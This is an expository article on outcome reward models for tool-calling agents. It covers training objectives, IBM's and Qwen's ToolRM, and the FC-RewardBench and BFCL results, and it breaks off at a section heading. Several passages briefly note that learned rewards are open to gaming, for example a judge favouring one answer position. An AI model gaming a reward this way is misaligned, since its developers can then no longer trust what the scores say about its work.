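# Outcome reward models for tool-use and agent trajectories

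## What a reward model for agents scores, and how it is trained and used

An outcome reward model for agents is a trained model that takes the record of what an AI agent did and returns one score for whether the agent achieved its task. The agent is a language model that acts through software, for example to rebook a flight, repair a program or fill in a web form. It acts by making function calls (also called tool calls), which are structured requests to run a named function with stated arguments. A run, or trajectory, is everything the agent did on one task and everything the environment sent back. Some outcome reward models score a whole run, and others score a single finished call.

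Developers want such scores because the same agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. If they can tell which run succeeded, they can give that one to the user or train the agent to produce more like it. Often no ready-made program can check this, and people are too slow to check thousands of runs a day.

### One run, four ways to judge it

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in simulated shops and airlines. In one of its retail tasks, shortened here to a single request, a customer wants to return a water bottle. The agent calls `get_order_details` for order #W2890441, and the result lists a blue steel bottle, item 2366567022, price $54.04, delivered. Once the customer agrees, the agent calls `return_delivered_order_items` with the order number, the item number and a credit card on file. The result shows the new status, "return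 requested", and the agent tells the customer that $54.04 will go back to the card.

| Method | What it examines in this run | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Success check | The shop's database after the run, and whether the agent's messages contain "54.04" | Pass or fail |
| Prompted judge | The transcript, plus written instructions on how to grade it | A verdict or grade |
| Outcome reward model | The transcript, or only the request, the tool descriptions and one call | One score |
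| Process reward model | The transcript up to each step: first the lookup, then the return | One score per step |

A success check is a program that decides whether an agent succeeded using the environment's state, a reference answer or tests, rather than a learned model. It is fast, and an agent's confident wording doesn't affect it. But somebody has to specify the right outcome of every task beforehand, and a pass shows only that the agent met the conditions the program checks. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could issue a return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy, and still pass.

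A prompted judge is a general language model asked to judge a run without being trained to do so. It needs no labelled data, and its instructions can include the shop's policy, but its grades tend to be coarse. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that a standard judge gave tied scores in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. To address this, they averaged all the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, instead of using only the most likely grade, as is usual.

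An outcome reward model learns to judge runs from labelled examples. It may be a scalar reward model, which outputs only a number, or a generative reward model, which writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. A process reward model scores each step of a run, so if the agent had returned the wrong item, a good one would mark down the second call but not the first. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as sparse but dependable when a trustworthy program supplies them, and process rewards as dense but produced by learned models, which can be biased, badly calibrated and open to gaming. On that account, an outcome reward model has both weaknesses, since it is learned and gives only one score per run.

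Outcome labels are easier to obtain than step labels because one test result labels a whole run, whereas labelling steps requires human annotators or many extra runs from each intermediate point. Steps are also harder to agree on. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared an automatic verifier with human labels and found lower agreement on process than on outcome in all three settings, which the paper attributes to the greater subjectivity of judging process.

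### From school mathematics to agents

Outcome reward models descend from the "verifiers" that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the label. For each test problem, they sampled another 100 solutions and kept the one the verifier scored highest. With the verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer per problem.

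The method already showed two weaknesses. Some solutions reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, so they were labeled correct in the training data. Performance also improved only up to about 400 samples per problem, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

Agent runs are harder to score, partly because they are much longer. The school solutions ran to at most 400 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) reports that agent runs often take 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. A reward model cannot score what does not fit into its input. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 12.5% of its software engineering runs could be scored with an input limit of 32,000 tokens, compared with 99.5% at 128,000.

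Unlike the facts of a word problem, the environment changes as the agent acts, so whether a call was right depends on the state of the environment when the agent made it. For example, the shop in τ-bench permits only one return or exchange per delivered order, so a mistaken call can permanently rule out the correct one.

The transcript does not show the full state of the database, because it contains only what the agent's calls return. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats agent tasks as partially observable decision processes, with a reward only at the final step. A reward model given only the transcript lacks the same information, so *VeriCUA* (2026), a system for agents that operate computers, inspects the machine before judging.

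Finally, many different runs can be correct. *EnvFactory* (2026) notes that an agent may make independent lookups in any order, and that parameters such as a limit on the number of results may vary harmlessly. Rewarding similarity to one reference run therefore penalizes other correct runs. *TIER* (2026) reports that training with such rewards collapsed on tasks that chain many calls. τ-bench avoids the problem by comparing end states instead of the steps taken, but this works only if each task has a single correct end state. To meet that condition, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times and rewrote instructions until they found no remaining ambiguity. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) also compares end states and acknowledges that this leaves out efficiency and the quality of the conversation.

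### Two training objectives

Write *x* for the task, including the descriptions of the available tools, *y* for a call or run, and *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score. One common objective learns from pairs. Each pair holds a successful attempt *y*₊ and a failed attempt *y*₋ at the same task, and the Bradley-Terry model turns their scores into a probability that the first is the better:

$$P(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_+)}}{e^{r(x,y_+)} + e^{r(x,y_-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

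Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big)\Big]$$

If the successful attempt scores 2 points higher, the model gives the correct order a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score on a task leaves it unchanged. A developer therefore cannot tell from a single score whether to accept a run. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025), which trains on pairs of function calls, adds a small penalty on the squared sum of each pair's two scores to keep the scores centred on zero.

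The other objective treats single runs as successes (*z* = 1) or failures (*z* = 0) and trains the model to output a probability of success *p*:

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[z \log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)\big]$$

Shum and colleagues obtain *p* from a language model that answers YES or NO after receiving the run. With *l*ᵧ and *l*ₙ for the log-probabilities of the two answers,

$$p = \frac{e^{l_y}}{e^{l_y} + e^{l_n}}$$

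Their labels come from running each project's tests. Cobbe and colleagues used the squared difference between *p* and *z* as their loss and found that switching to the logarithmic form above made a negligible difference.

The choice between training on pairs and on single runs matters more. Pairs need a success and a failure on the same task, so tasks that the agent always or never solves can't be used. Classification can use every labelled run, and it produces a number that a developer can compare with a threshold. But a classifier can reduce its loss by recognising which tasks are hard, without learning to tell a good run from a bad one on the same task. Such a model may score well on a mix of tasks and still be useless for choosing between two attempts at one of them. Two measures used in the later cases apply here. AUC is the chance that a random successful run scores above a random failed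 one. Calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's predicted probability of success and the actual success rate.

### Selection, filtering and reinforcement learning

Best-of-*n* selection means sampling *n* calls or runs for one task and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. It leaves the agent unchanged but takes *n* times as much compute. The gain cannot exceed that of a perfect selector, which succeeds whenever at least one candidate does. On Terminal-Bench V2, Kwok and colleagues calculate that a perfect selector with access to all the runs on the public leaderboard would solve 98.9% of tasks. Their own selector, a prompted model, reached 86.5%.

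Developers can also use scores to filter training data. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes for mathematics, they sample many outputs, discard those with wrong answers and train the model further on the rest. Where no reference answer exists, a reward model can choose which outputs to discard. Agarwal and colleagues found that training on the half of a data set that their reward model scored highest produced a better function-calling model than training on the whole set. However, if the filter misses a failed run, the model is trained to imitate it.

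Reinforcement learning uses the score directly, as the quantity that training increases. The method in most of the later cases is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeekMath introduced. For each task the agent produces a group of *G* runs, and the reward model or success check gives them rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G. Each run then receives an advantage, which measures how far it stands above or below its group:

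$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of the text in runs with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. In full, each token *t* that the agent wrote in run *i* contributes the quantity

$$g_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

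Training maximises the average of these quantities, first over the tokens of each run and then over the runs in the group. *ρ* is the probability of the token under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced the run. Clipping removes the incentive to move *ρ* beyond a narrow band around 1, and the last term penalises drift from a reference model.

If one of four runs succeeds and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four fail, a success check returns four zeros, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group, a limitation that Gill and colleagues stress. A learned score almost never produces exact ties, so it avoids this problem, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Four failed runs with scores of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 receive advantages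 from −1.34 to +1.34, nearly as large as those in a group with a real success. The agent therefore learns from the differences just as strongly when they are noise as when they reflect partial progress.

### The same judge with a weaker agent

Two measures describe a judge that accepts or rejects runs. Precision is the share of accepted runs that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge accepts. Precision depends on the agent as well as the judge, as a worked example shows.

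Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of its runs, and a judge accepts 80% of successes and 20% of failures. Out of 100 runs, the judge accepts 32 successes and 12 failures, so its precision is 32/44, or 73%. If the agent makes four independent attempts at a task, and one is picked at random from those the judge accepts, or from all four if it accepts none, the pick succeeds 67% of the time. With an agent that succeeds in only 10% of runs, the same judge accepts 8 successes and 18 failures out of 100, so its precision falls to 31%.

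| | Agent succeeds in 40% of runs | Agent succeeds in 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's recall | 80% | 80% |
| Judge's precision | 73% | 31% |
| Success with one run | 40% | 10% |
| Success with the judge's pick from four | 67% | 22% |
| Success with a perfect selector from four | 87% | 34% |

The judge is the same, but more than two thirds of the trajectories it accepts are now failures. It is still useful for selection, since it more than doubles the weak agent's success rate. But if it were used to filter training data, most of the resulting set would be failures.

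The same effect appears in computer use. One judge in VeriCUA's comparison, based on a model that handles both images and text, had similar false-positive rates in two environments. It accepted 27.9% of failed runs on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and 24.8% on ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific software. Its precision was 68.2% on OSWorld but 42.9% on ScienceBoard. These figures imply that about 44% of the OSWorld runs had succeeded, against about 24% on ScienceBoard. Recall was also lower on ScienceBoard, at 60% against 75%, but equal recall would have raised precision there only to about 48%, so most of the drop comes from successes being rarer.

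More attempts do not remove the problem, because as the number of runs grows, the accuracy of a random pick among the accepted ones approaches the judge's precision but cannot exceed it. The first agent in the example can therefore never pass 73% this way. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, demonstrated such a ceiling on short programming problems. They accepted solutions that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked them with a much more thorough set. A larger share of the weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong, and some of these models could not match a stronger model's single attempt, however many samples they drew. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10. A reward model that ranks runs can do better than a random pick among accepted ones if its highest scores are also its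 most reliable. The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 samples is a reason to test whether they are.

### Three kinds of transfer

A reward model is of little use if it works only on the agent runs it was trained on. Claims that a reward model "generalises" can mean quite different things.

Transfer to new tools means scoring calls to functions that were absent from training. The reward model's input usually includes the new function's description, so the model can check the call against it. In the water-bottle example, this would mean judging a call to a refund function that was not in the training data, written in a format that was common there.

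Transfer to new environments is harder because the agent's possible actions, its observations and the criteria for success may all differ. Researchers usually test it on held-out environments, which the reward model did not see in training. Xia and colleagues, for example, trained their reward model on runs from a web shop, a simulated household and simulated science experiments, then tested it on other environments, including text games and office tools.

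In transfer to new agents, the tasks and tools stay the same, but a different language model produces the runs. That model words its messages differently and makes different mistakes. It may also succeed more or less often, which alone changes the reward model's precision. Xia and colleagues, for example, trained a reward model on runs by an 8-billion-parameter model, then used it to select among runs by a 70-billion-parameter model.

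A reward model that transfers to new agents may not transfer to new benchmarks. Gill and colleagues tested a small model called Precog-RM, which predicts a run's outcome by comparing it with a few labelled runs of the same task. When they trained it on runs from two agents instead of one, its average AUC on runs by an unseen agent rose from 0.795 to 0.835. On unseen benchmarks, it performed no better than an untrained version, even though the labelled runs from each new task should have made transfer easier. Kwok and colleagues cite weak transfer across domains as a reason to use a prompted reward model instead of a trained one.

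In reinforcement learning, a reward model has to transfer to new agents, because every update changes the agent it scores. DeepSeekMath warns that an old reward model may no longer be adequate for the current agent, so it kept training the reward model on fresh outputs, mixed with 10% of older data.

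## IBM's ToolRM: scoring single function calls

The smallest thing to score is an agent's next move, which is the function call or short list of calls it makes to answer a request. In September 2025, Agarwal and colleagues at IBM Research described ToolRM, a scalar reward model that scores these moves. It takes as input the descriptions of the available functions, the conversation so far and a proposed call. ToolRM scores the call before it runs, so the score cannot depend on the call's result.

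The paper's sample input shows how small the errors can be. A user asks whether a lightly active person who weighs 150 pounds and is 5 feet 10 inches tall will get type 2 diabetes. The function `diabetes_prediction` takes a weight in pounds, a height in inches and an activity level, and the proposed call gives 150, 68 and "lightly active". All three arguments have the right names and types, but the height is wrong because 5 feet 10 inches is 70 inches.

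### Making wrong answers

The correct calls in ToolRM's training pairs came from public datasets: APIGen for single requests, Schema-Guided Dialogue for conversations of several turns, and a smaller set of requests that the system lacks the information to answer. To get wrong calls, Agarwal and colleagues had 11 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, attempt the same requests. They discarded outputs that exactly matched the reference call and treated the rest as wrong. Keeping one wrong output per request left 180,000 pairs, of which 85,000 were single-turn, 85,000 multi-turn and 10,000 from the third set.

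These datasets are popular for training, so the 11 models might have reproduced answers from their training data. To prevent this, the researchers replaced function and parameter names with random strings and reordered the entries in each function's description, without changing the meaning of the task. This probably also helps the reward model handle new tools, because it has to rely on the descriptions instead of familiar names.

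ToolRM comes in three sizes, built on Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. In each, a layer that outputs a single number replaces the one that predicts the next word. Training makes one pass over the pairs, using the pairwise loss from the previous section plus the term that centres scores on zero:

$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_+) + r(x,y_-)\big)^2\Big], \qquad \eta = 0.01$$

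The pairwise loss is the same whether the right and wrong calls score 5 and 3 or +1 and −1, but the new term adds 0.64 in the first case and nothing in the second. Training therefore pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero, which gives the sign of a score some meaning. (The paper prints the term with a plus sign in a quantity to be maximised, which would push scores away from zero. It centres them only as a penalty.)

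### FC-RewardBench

The same paper introduced FC-RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the right call above a wrong one. Its 1,500 items come from the single-turn parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark. Each item has a request, a list of functions, the reference call and one wrong call generated by one of 25 models. In the paper's example, the wrong call sets `player_count` to 5 instead of 6.

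A wrong parameter value is the most common error, with 650 cases. Another 403 calls name the wrong function, and 245 answers contain the wrong number of calls. The rest omit an optional parameter (78) or a required one (45), use a wrong type (43), add an unexpected parameter (21) or have a broken format (15). A program that only compared calls with the functions' descriptions could catch the last four types of error, but they make up 8% of the benchmark. Finding most of the other errors requires working out what the user wanted.

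Agarwal and colleagues tested eight general reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, that score well on RewardBench, a benchmark mostly about ordinary text. On function calls, these models were inconsistent and generally weaker than the best systems. Six prompted judges, with 70 to 685 billion parameters, all exceeded 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter ToolRMs beat every other model, and even the smallest ToolRM beat one of the judges, gpt-oss-120B. The judges had the advantage of comparing the two calls side by side, while the reward models scored each call separately. All six judges date from 2024 or 2025, so ToolRM's lead may not hold against newer ones.

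ToolRM also had an advantage, because by the paper's counts, 1,088 of the 1,500 wrong calls came from models that had also produced wrong calls for its training. Qwen2.5-0.5B alone made 687 of them. So although the benchmark is a reasonable test of transfer to new tools, it is a weak test of transfer to new agents.

As of August 2026, the Hugging Face page for the paper by Agarwal and colleagues linked to the benchmark data but not to any ToolRM weights. Researchers can therefore test other reward models on the benchmark more easily than they can test ToolRM itself.

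### How much the 0.84 correlation shows

Agarwal and colleagues argue that a test on fixed pairs, which takes little compute, can stand in for experiments that take more. They used 11 reward models, the eight general ones and the three ToolRMs, to pick the best of 32 calls from each of six generators (the models that write the calls) on five benchmarks. For each generator and benchmark, they correlated the resulting accuracy with the reward models' scores on FC-RewardBench. The correlation averaged 0.84 overall and between 0.62 and 0.94 for individual generators.

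Each of these correlations rests on 11 points, and three of them are different sizes of one model trained on the same data. If those three do well on both measures, they can produce a high correlation almost alone. Even if the two measures were unrelated within the eight general models and within the three ToolRMs, a gap between the groups of three times the within-group spread on both measures would give an expected correlation of about 0.64. A gap of five times the spread would give about 0.83.

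A gap that large is unlikely, because the general models differed a good deal among themselves. The ToolRMs therefore probably account for some of the correlation, but not all of it. The correlation for the eight general models alone would show how much, but the paper reports only the combined figure. Without the separate figure, the benchmark is more useful for showing that a reward model has learned something about function calls than for choosing between two general models with similar scores.

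### Picking the best of 32 calls

Selecting among sampled calls is a stronger test, because the calls come from models that did not supply ToolRM's training data. Agarwal and colleagues used models from Qwen3 and from xLAM-2, a series specialised in function calling. They compared ToolRM's pick from 32 samples with the same model's greedy answer, produced by taking the most likely next token at every step.

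The smallest generator gained the most. On the average of five benchmarks (two levels of API-Bank, ToolAlpaca, NexusRaven and SealTools), Qwen3-0.6B rose from 39.5% to 64.4% with the 14-billion-parameter ToolRM, slightly above the 63.8% that Qwen3-32B achieved with one greedy answer. The two approaches don't use equal compute, though, since the small model has to write 32 calls and a much larger one has to score them all. Qwen3-8B gained 6.8 points and reached 70.5%, while xLAM-2-32B gained only 2.1. The "up to 25%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the weakest generator's gain in percentage points.

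The results on BFCL are more mixed. The table shows percent accuracy for the greedy answer, then for the answer chosen by the 14-billion-parameter ToolRM. "Live" is one of BFCL's two single-turn categories here.

| Generator | Overall | Single-turn, live | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.7 → 61.1 | 71.4 → 80.0 | 10.3 → 14.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.5 → 65.0 | 80.3 → 83.6 | 17.8 → 22.8 |
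| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 → 67.1 | 80.1 → 83.0 | 26.4 → 31.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.6 → 69.2 | 82.2 → 83.6 | 33.8 → 34.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.2 → 70.6 | 82.8 → 84.2 | 38.3 → 39.6 |
| xLAM-2-1B | 54.1 → 57.3 | 54.8 → 60.9 | 35.1 → 34.3 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 64.7 → 66.7 | 63.0 → 65.5 | 52.8 → 51.6 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 71.1 → 72.5 | 67.8 → 72.5 | 67.0 → 61.6 |
| xLAM-2-32B | 76.3 → 76.5 | 75.4 → 77.4 | 65.3 → 63.3 |

Every generator improves on single-turn requests. With selection, Qwen3-1.7B's total single-turn errors fell from 742 to 573. Wrong parameter values fell by 28%, wrong function names by 37%, and badly formed outputs from 86 to 34.

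One kind of error, calling a function when none fitted the request, rose from 185 cases to 210. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that ToolRM tends to favour making a call even when none is appropriate. This tendency could not have shown up on FC-RewardBench, because the right answer to every item in it is a function call.

### Why multi-turn results fall

On BFCL's multi-turn tests, all four xLAM-2 models score lower with ToolRM than without it. The two largest Qwen3 models also score lower with the 7-billion-parameter ToolRM, and Qwen3-32B drops from 38.3% to 35.3%. The paper describes the gains as consistent across benchmarks and model families, which is true of BFCL's single-turn scores but not its multi-turn scores. The paper doesn't explain the losses, but its design suggests several possible reasons.

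Small errors add up over a long task. If a task takes ten independent steps and all must be right, a 67% success rate corresponds to 96.1% accuracy per step, and 61.6% to 95.3%. ToolRM could therefore have caused the whole loss on Llama-xLAM-2-8B by lowering per-step accuracy by less than one point. A strong generator is usually right, so a reward model has few errors to correct and many right calls it might replace with wrong ones. Sampling adds to the risk because the greedy answer may not be among the 32 candidates.

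The preference for making a call could also do more harm in a conversation, where an agent has to recognise when to stop calling functions and answer the user or ask for a missing detail. Only 10,000 of ToolRM's 180,000 training pairs were specifically about requests the system could not answer.

The training objective may also matter, because BFCL evaluates multi-turn tasks by the final state and the responses, whereas ToolRM was trained to recognise the next call in a reference dialogue. A call can look right as a reply to the last message and still leave the environment in a state that makes later steps harder. As future work, Agarwal and colleagues propose adding tool and environment state to the training data, which they say could help models recover from failed calls.

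No experiment has tested any of these explanations. One could distinguish between them by replacing the greedy call only when ToolRM scores another call much higher, and by counting how often ToolRM replaces a correct decision not to call a function.

### Filtering training data and coping with noise

For the filtering experiment in the previous section, Agarwal and colleagues collected 16,000 function-calling examples from sources that did not overlap with ToolRM's training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on all the examples, a random half, and the half that ToolRM-14B scored highest. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 54.0% before fine-tuning to 61.0% with the full set, 58.4% with the random half, and 62.5% with the highest-scoring half.

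The results for individual benchmarks narrow the finding considerably.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | API-Bank-1 | API-Bank-2 | Mean of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 67.9 | 66.2 | 47.5 |
| All 16,000 examples | 57.4 | 63.5 | 61.3 |
| Random 8,000 | 49.9 | 54.1 | 61.7 |
| ToolRM's best 8,000 | 63.7 | 66.2 | 61.3 |

The whole advantage of filtering comes from the two levels of API-Bank, where fine-tuning on all the data made the model worse than it was before. ToolRM's selection avoided most of that damage. Filtering made no difference overall on the other four benchmarks, so it did not make the model better at function calling in general.

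A later version of the paper extends its claims to robustness against noisy input and to reinforcement learning. The effect of noise depends heavily on its type. *When Simulation Lies* tested 21 function-calling models against 22 types of disturbance, each matched to a documented real-world failure. Accuracy fell by less than 5% when the disturbance affected what the agent observes, by roughly 30% when it affected how the environment responds, and by roughly 40% when it affected information relevant to the reward. ToolRM's scrambled names prepare it for unfamiliar wording in function descriptions, but not for a tool that fails after the call, since ToolRM scores the call before it runs.

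### Rewarding calls by rule

When a reinforcement learning task comes with a reference call, a program can compute the reward without a learned model. The hard part is deciding how much credit a partly correct call deserves. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) argue that matching only the final answer gives too little feedback when an agent can call several tools with many parameters. Their reward gives separate credit for each part of a call.

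According to the project page from Lifelong Agents, the ToolRL reward is the sum of a format score of 0 or 1 and a correctness score between −3 and 3. The correctness score combines the overlap between the predicted and reference tool names, the overlap between parameter names, and the number of parameter values that match exactly. In the diabetes example, the call has the right tool name, the right set of parameter names, and two of three correct values. If the tool name, the set of parameter names, and each value count for one point, the call earns four points out of five, or 1.8 on a linear scale from −3 to 3. An all-or-nothing reward would score the same call as a complete failure.

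Qian and colleagues trained models with GRPO on this reward and improved on the base models by 17% and on models fine-tuned on worked examples by 15%. An all-or-nothing reward can also work. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* rewards a call only if its format is valid and it is functionally correct, and its 7- and 14-billion-parameter models clearly outperformed GPT-4o, a much larger general model from 2024. The two projects trained under different conditions, so their headline results do not show which reward is better.

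Partial credit can reward an agent for correct arguments attached to the wrong tool, a problem that *MATCH* (2026) calls credit leakage. In the water-bottle task, an agent that called the exchange function instead of the return function could still supply the right order and item numbers. A reward that adds up the parts would give it credit for them, even though the mistaken exchange would use up the one return or exchange that the shop allows. To prevent this, MATCH goes through the reference calls one by one and pairs each with the most similar unused predicted call that has the same function name.

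MATCH excludes requests that need no function call from reinforcement learning, so the agent gets no reward for recognising them. This same ability declined when ToolRM selected calls.

Like other success checks, a matching rule needs the right answer beforehand, whereas ToolRM can score a call for a request that nobody has answered, so it can be used after deployment. ToolRM adds much less on training tasks that have reference answers, because its own labels came from matching. Neither method handles a correct call in a run that later fails. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* addresses that problem with a process reward model.

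### When a different call is also correct

ToolRM's training data and ToolRL's reward are both based on the assumption that a call is wrong to the extent that it differs from the reference. This is sound when a call gives a height of 68 inches instead of 70, but not when the user's request allows two spellings of a city or the agent states a default value that the reference leaves out. The least clear cases in FC-RewardBench are the 78 calls that lack an optional parameter, because the function accepts such a call and only the request can show whether the parameter mattered.

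The assumption fails more often for better models. Suppose 5% of correct calls differ harmlessly from the reference. If a model is right half the time, 100 attempts include 50 real errors and 2.5 correct calls that fail the match, so about 5% of the calls labeled wrong are right. If a model is right 95% of the time, 100 attempts include 5 real errors and 4.75 correct calls that fail the match, so nearly half of the calls labeled wrong are right.

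This arithmetic supports IBM's decision to collect mistakes from small and medium-sized models, since most of those models' mismatches are probably real errors. It also means the recipe will work less well with stronger agents, which make the subtler mistakes that a reward model most needs to learn.

The mislabelled pairs systematically push ToolRM towards the habits of whoever wrote the dataset, because the reference is always the preferred call, even when both calls are correct. Scrambling removes habits tied to particular names, but not habits in how to write dates or whether to fill in optional parameters.

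Most of the evaluations of ToolRM cannot reveal this bias. On the five benchmarks where Qwen3-0.6B gained 25 points, a call counts as correct only if its tool names and all its arguments exactly match the reference. A reward model that had learned the usual format of reference answers would raise these scores even if users noticed no improvement. BFCL scores its multi-turn tasks on final states and responses instead, and ToolRM's results were weakest on them. This is consistent with the bias but does not confirm it, because those tasks are also longer.

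A direct test could have people, or a program that runs the calls, check a sample of the 180,000 answers labeled wrong and count how many do what the user asked. The paper gives no such count. In reinforcement learning, partial credit reduces the effect of this kind of mislabeling, because a correct call with one differently written value loses only a fraction of its reward under ToolRL's scheme but all of it under a strict match.

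Some newer work does not rely on a single reference. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) uses language models to judge from the conversation record whether the agent reached the user's goal, and reports more than 90% agreement between these judges and people. *ToolRM: Towards Agentic Tool-Use Reward Modeling* (2025) presents the Qwen team's reward model, also called ToolRM, which learns from graded rule-based scores. The paper also introduces a harder version of IBM's benchmark, built with mistakes from seven leading models.

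## The Qwen team's ToolRM and Plan-RewardBench: judges that compare

*One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ToolRM from Alibaba's Qwen team a month after IBM's paper on a separate model with the same name. IBM's model scores each call independently, while the Qwen team's is a generative reward model that takes a conversation and two candidate responses, writes an evaluation of both and picks one.

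Comparing two responses is easier than grading one, because the judge can concentrate on where they differ. But a comparison gives a developer less information, since the better response may still be wrong.

### From seven datasets to 30,000 pairs

Li and colleagues built the training data from seven public datasets of function-calling conversations, on subjects from flight bookings to stock prices. They split the conversations into about 119,000 pieces, each made up of an assistant message (the response) and everything before it (the context). They kept a piece only if its calls matched the tools' descriptions and the next message in the conversation did not report a failed call. The response in each remaining piece became the reference answer.

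Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Qwen models then responded to the same contexts. The mistakes in the Qwen team's data are probably subtler than the wrong calls Agarwal and colleagues collected, because those came from open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters.

A program scored each answer against the reference. An answer gets 0 if it has the wrong number of calls or contains the same call twice. Otherwise, the program takes each of the *N* reference calls *c*ᵢ and looks for the most similar predicted call *ĉ* with the same function name:

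$$s_i = \max_{\hat{c}}\ \mathbb{1}[\text{name}(\hat{c}) = \text{name}(c_i)] \cdot \text{sim}(\hat{c}, c_i), \qquad s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

The similarity is the number of parameters with the same value in both calls, divided by the number of distinct parameters in either call. In the diabetes example from the previous section, the reference call has a weight of 150, a height of 70 and the activity level "lightly active". Four possible answers would score as follows.

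| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| The reference call | 3/3 = 1 |
| All three values right, plus one extra parameter | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Height of 68 instead of 70 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| The reference call, plus a second call to another function | 0 |

Any two sampled answers to the same context can form a training pair if their scores differ, so the preferred answer may be incorrect. For example, pairing the second answer in the table with the third would teach the judge to prefer an answer with an unnecessary parameter to one with a wrong height.

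Like IBM's labels, the score penalises harmless differences from the reference, but one filter reduces this problem. Li and colleagues dropped contexts where none of the five models scored 1, reasoning that the context or the reference was probably faulty. They also dropped contexts where all five scored 1, which left nothing to compare.

When neither the reference nor the answer contains a function call, the answer scores 1 regardless of its text. The judge can therefore learn from this data when an answer should not call a function, but not whether a written reply is true.

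To choose 30,000 pairs from this pool, the researchers grouped the pairs by source dataset and by the difference between the two scores, in steps of 0.1. They drew as evenly as they could from the groups, taking the most complex pairs in each first. They measured complexity as the number of calls in the reference plus the number of arguments in those calls. A reference with no calls has a complexity of zero, so pairs about when not to call a function came last in each group, and the final set may contain few of them.

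On the benchmark described below, a judge trained on the balanced set scored 71.9%, compared with 67.2% for one trained on 30,000 randomly chosen pairs. Expanding the balanced set to 40,000 pairs lowered accuracy, which Li and colleagues attribute to the simpler pairs this added.

### Training a judge to reason and pick

The team trained the judge with GRPO, which here improves the reward model instead of the agent. For each pair, the judge writes eight evaluations, each ending in a choice. An evaluation earns a reward of 1 if it chooses the higher-scoring answer and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a right choice made for a bad reason still earns 1.

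The instructions list what to penalise, including invented information, repeated calls and needless requests for clarification. Removing this list from training lowered accuracy by 3.2 points and shortened the average output from 1,204 to 694 tokens. Half of the training prompts show the two answers in reverse order, which stops the model from earning rewards by favouring one position.

In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues trained a model to predict the program's score for one answer at a time. It overfitted, learning to reproduce the distribution of scores in the training data instead of analysing the answers, and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks, so they switched to comparing answers. A classifier can take a similar shortcut by recognising hard tasks, and pairs remove that shortcut because both answers belong to the same task. However, Li and colleagues give no numbers for the failed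 model, and IBM's ToolRM shows that a model can train on pairs and still score answers one at a time.

Comparing also takes more computation when there are many candidates. GRPO with eight runs per task needs eight scores from a scalar model. A judge that compares every pair makes 28 comparisons, or 56 if it judges each pair in both orders. A prompt that lists all the candidates avoids this, but only if they all fit in the model's input.

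### TRBench-BFCL and the cost of answering twice

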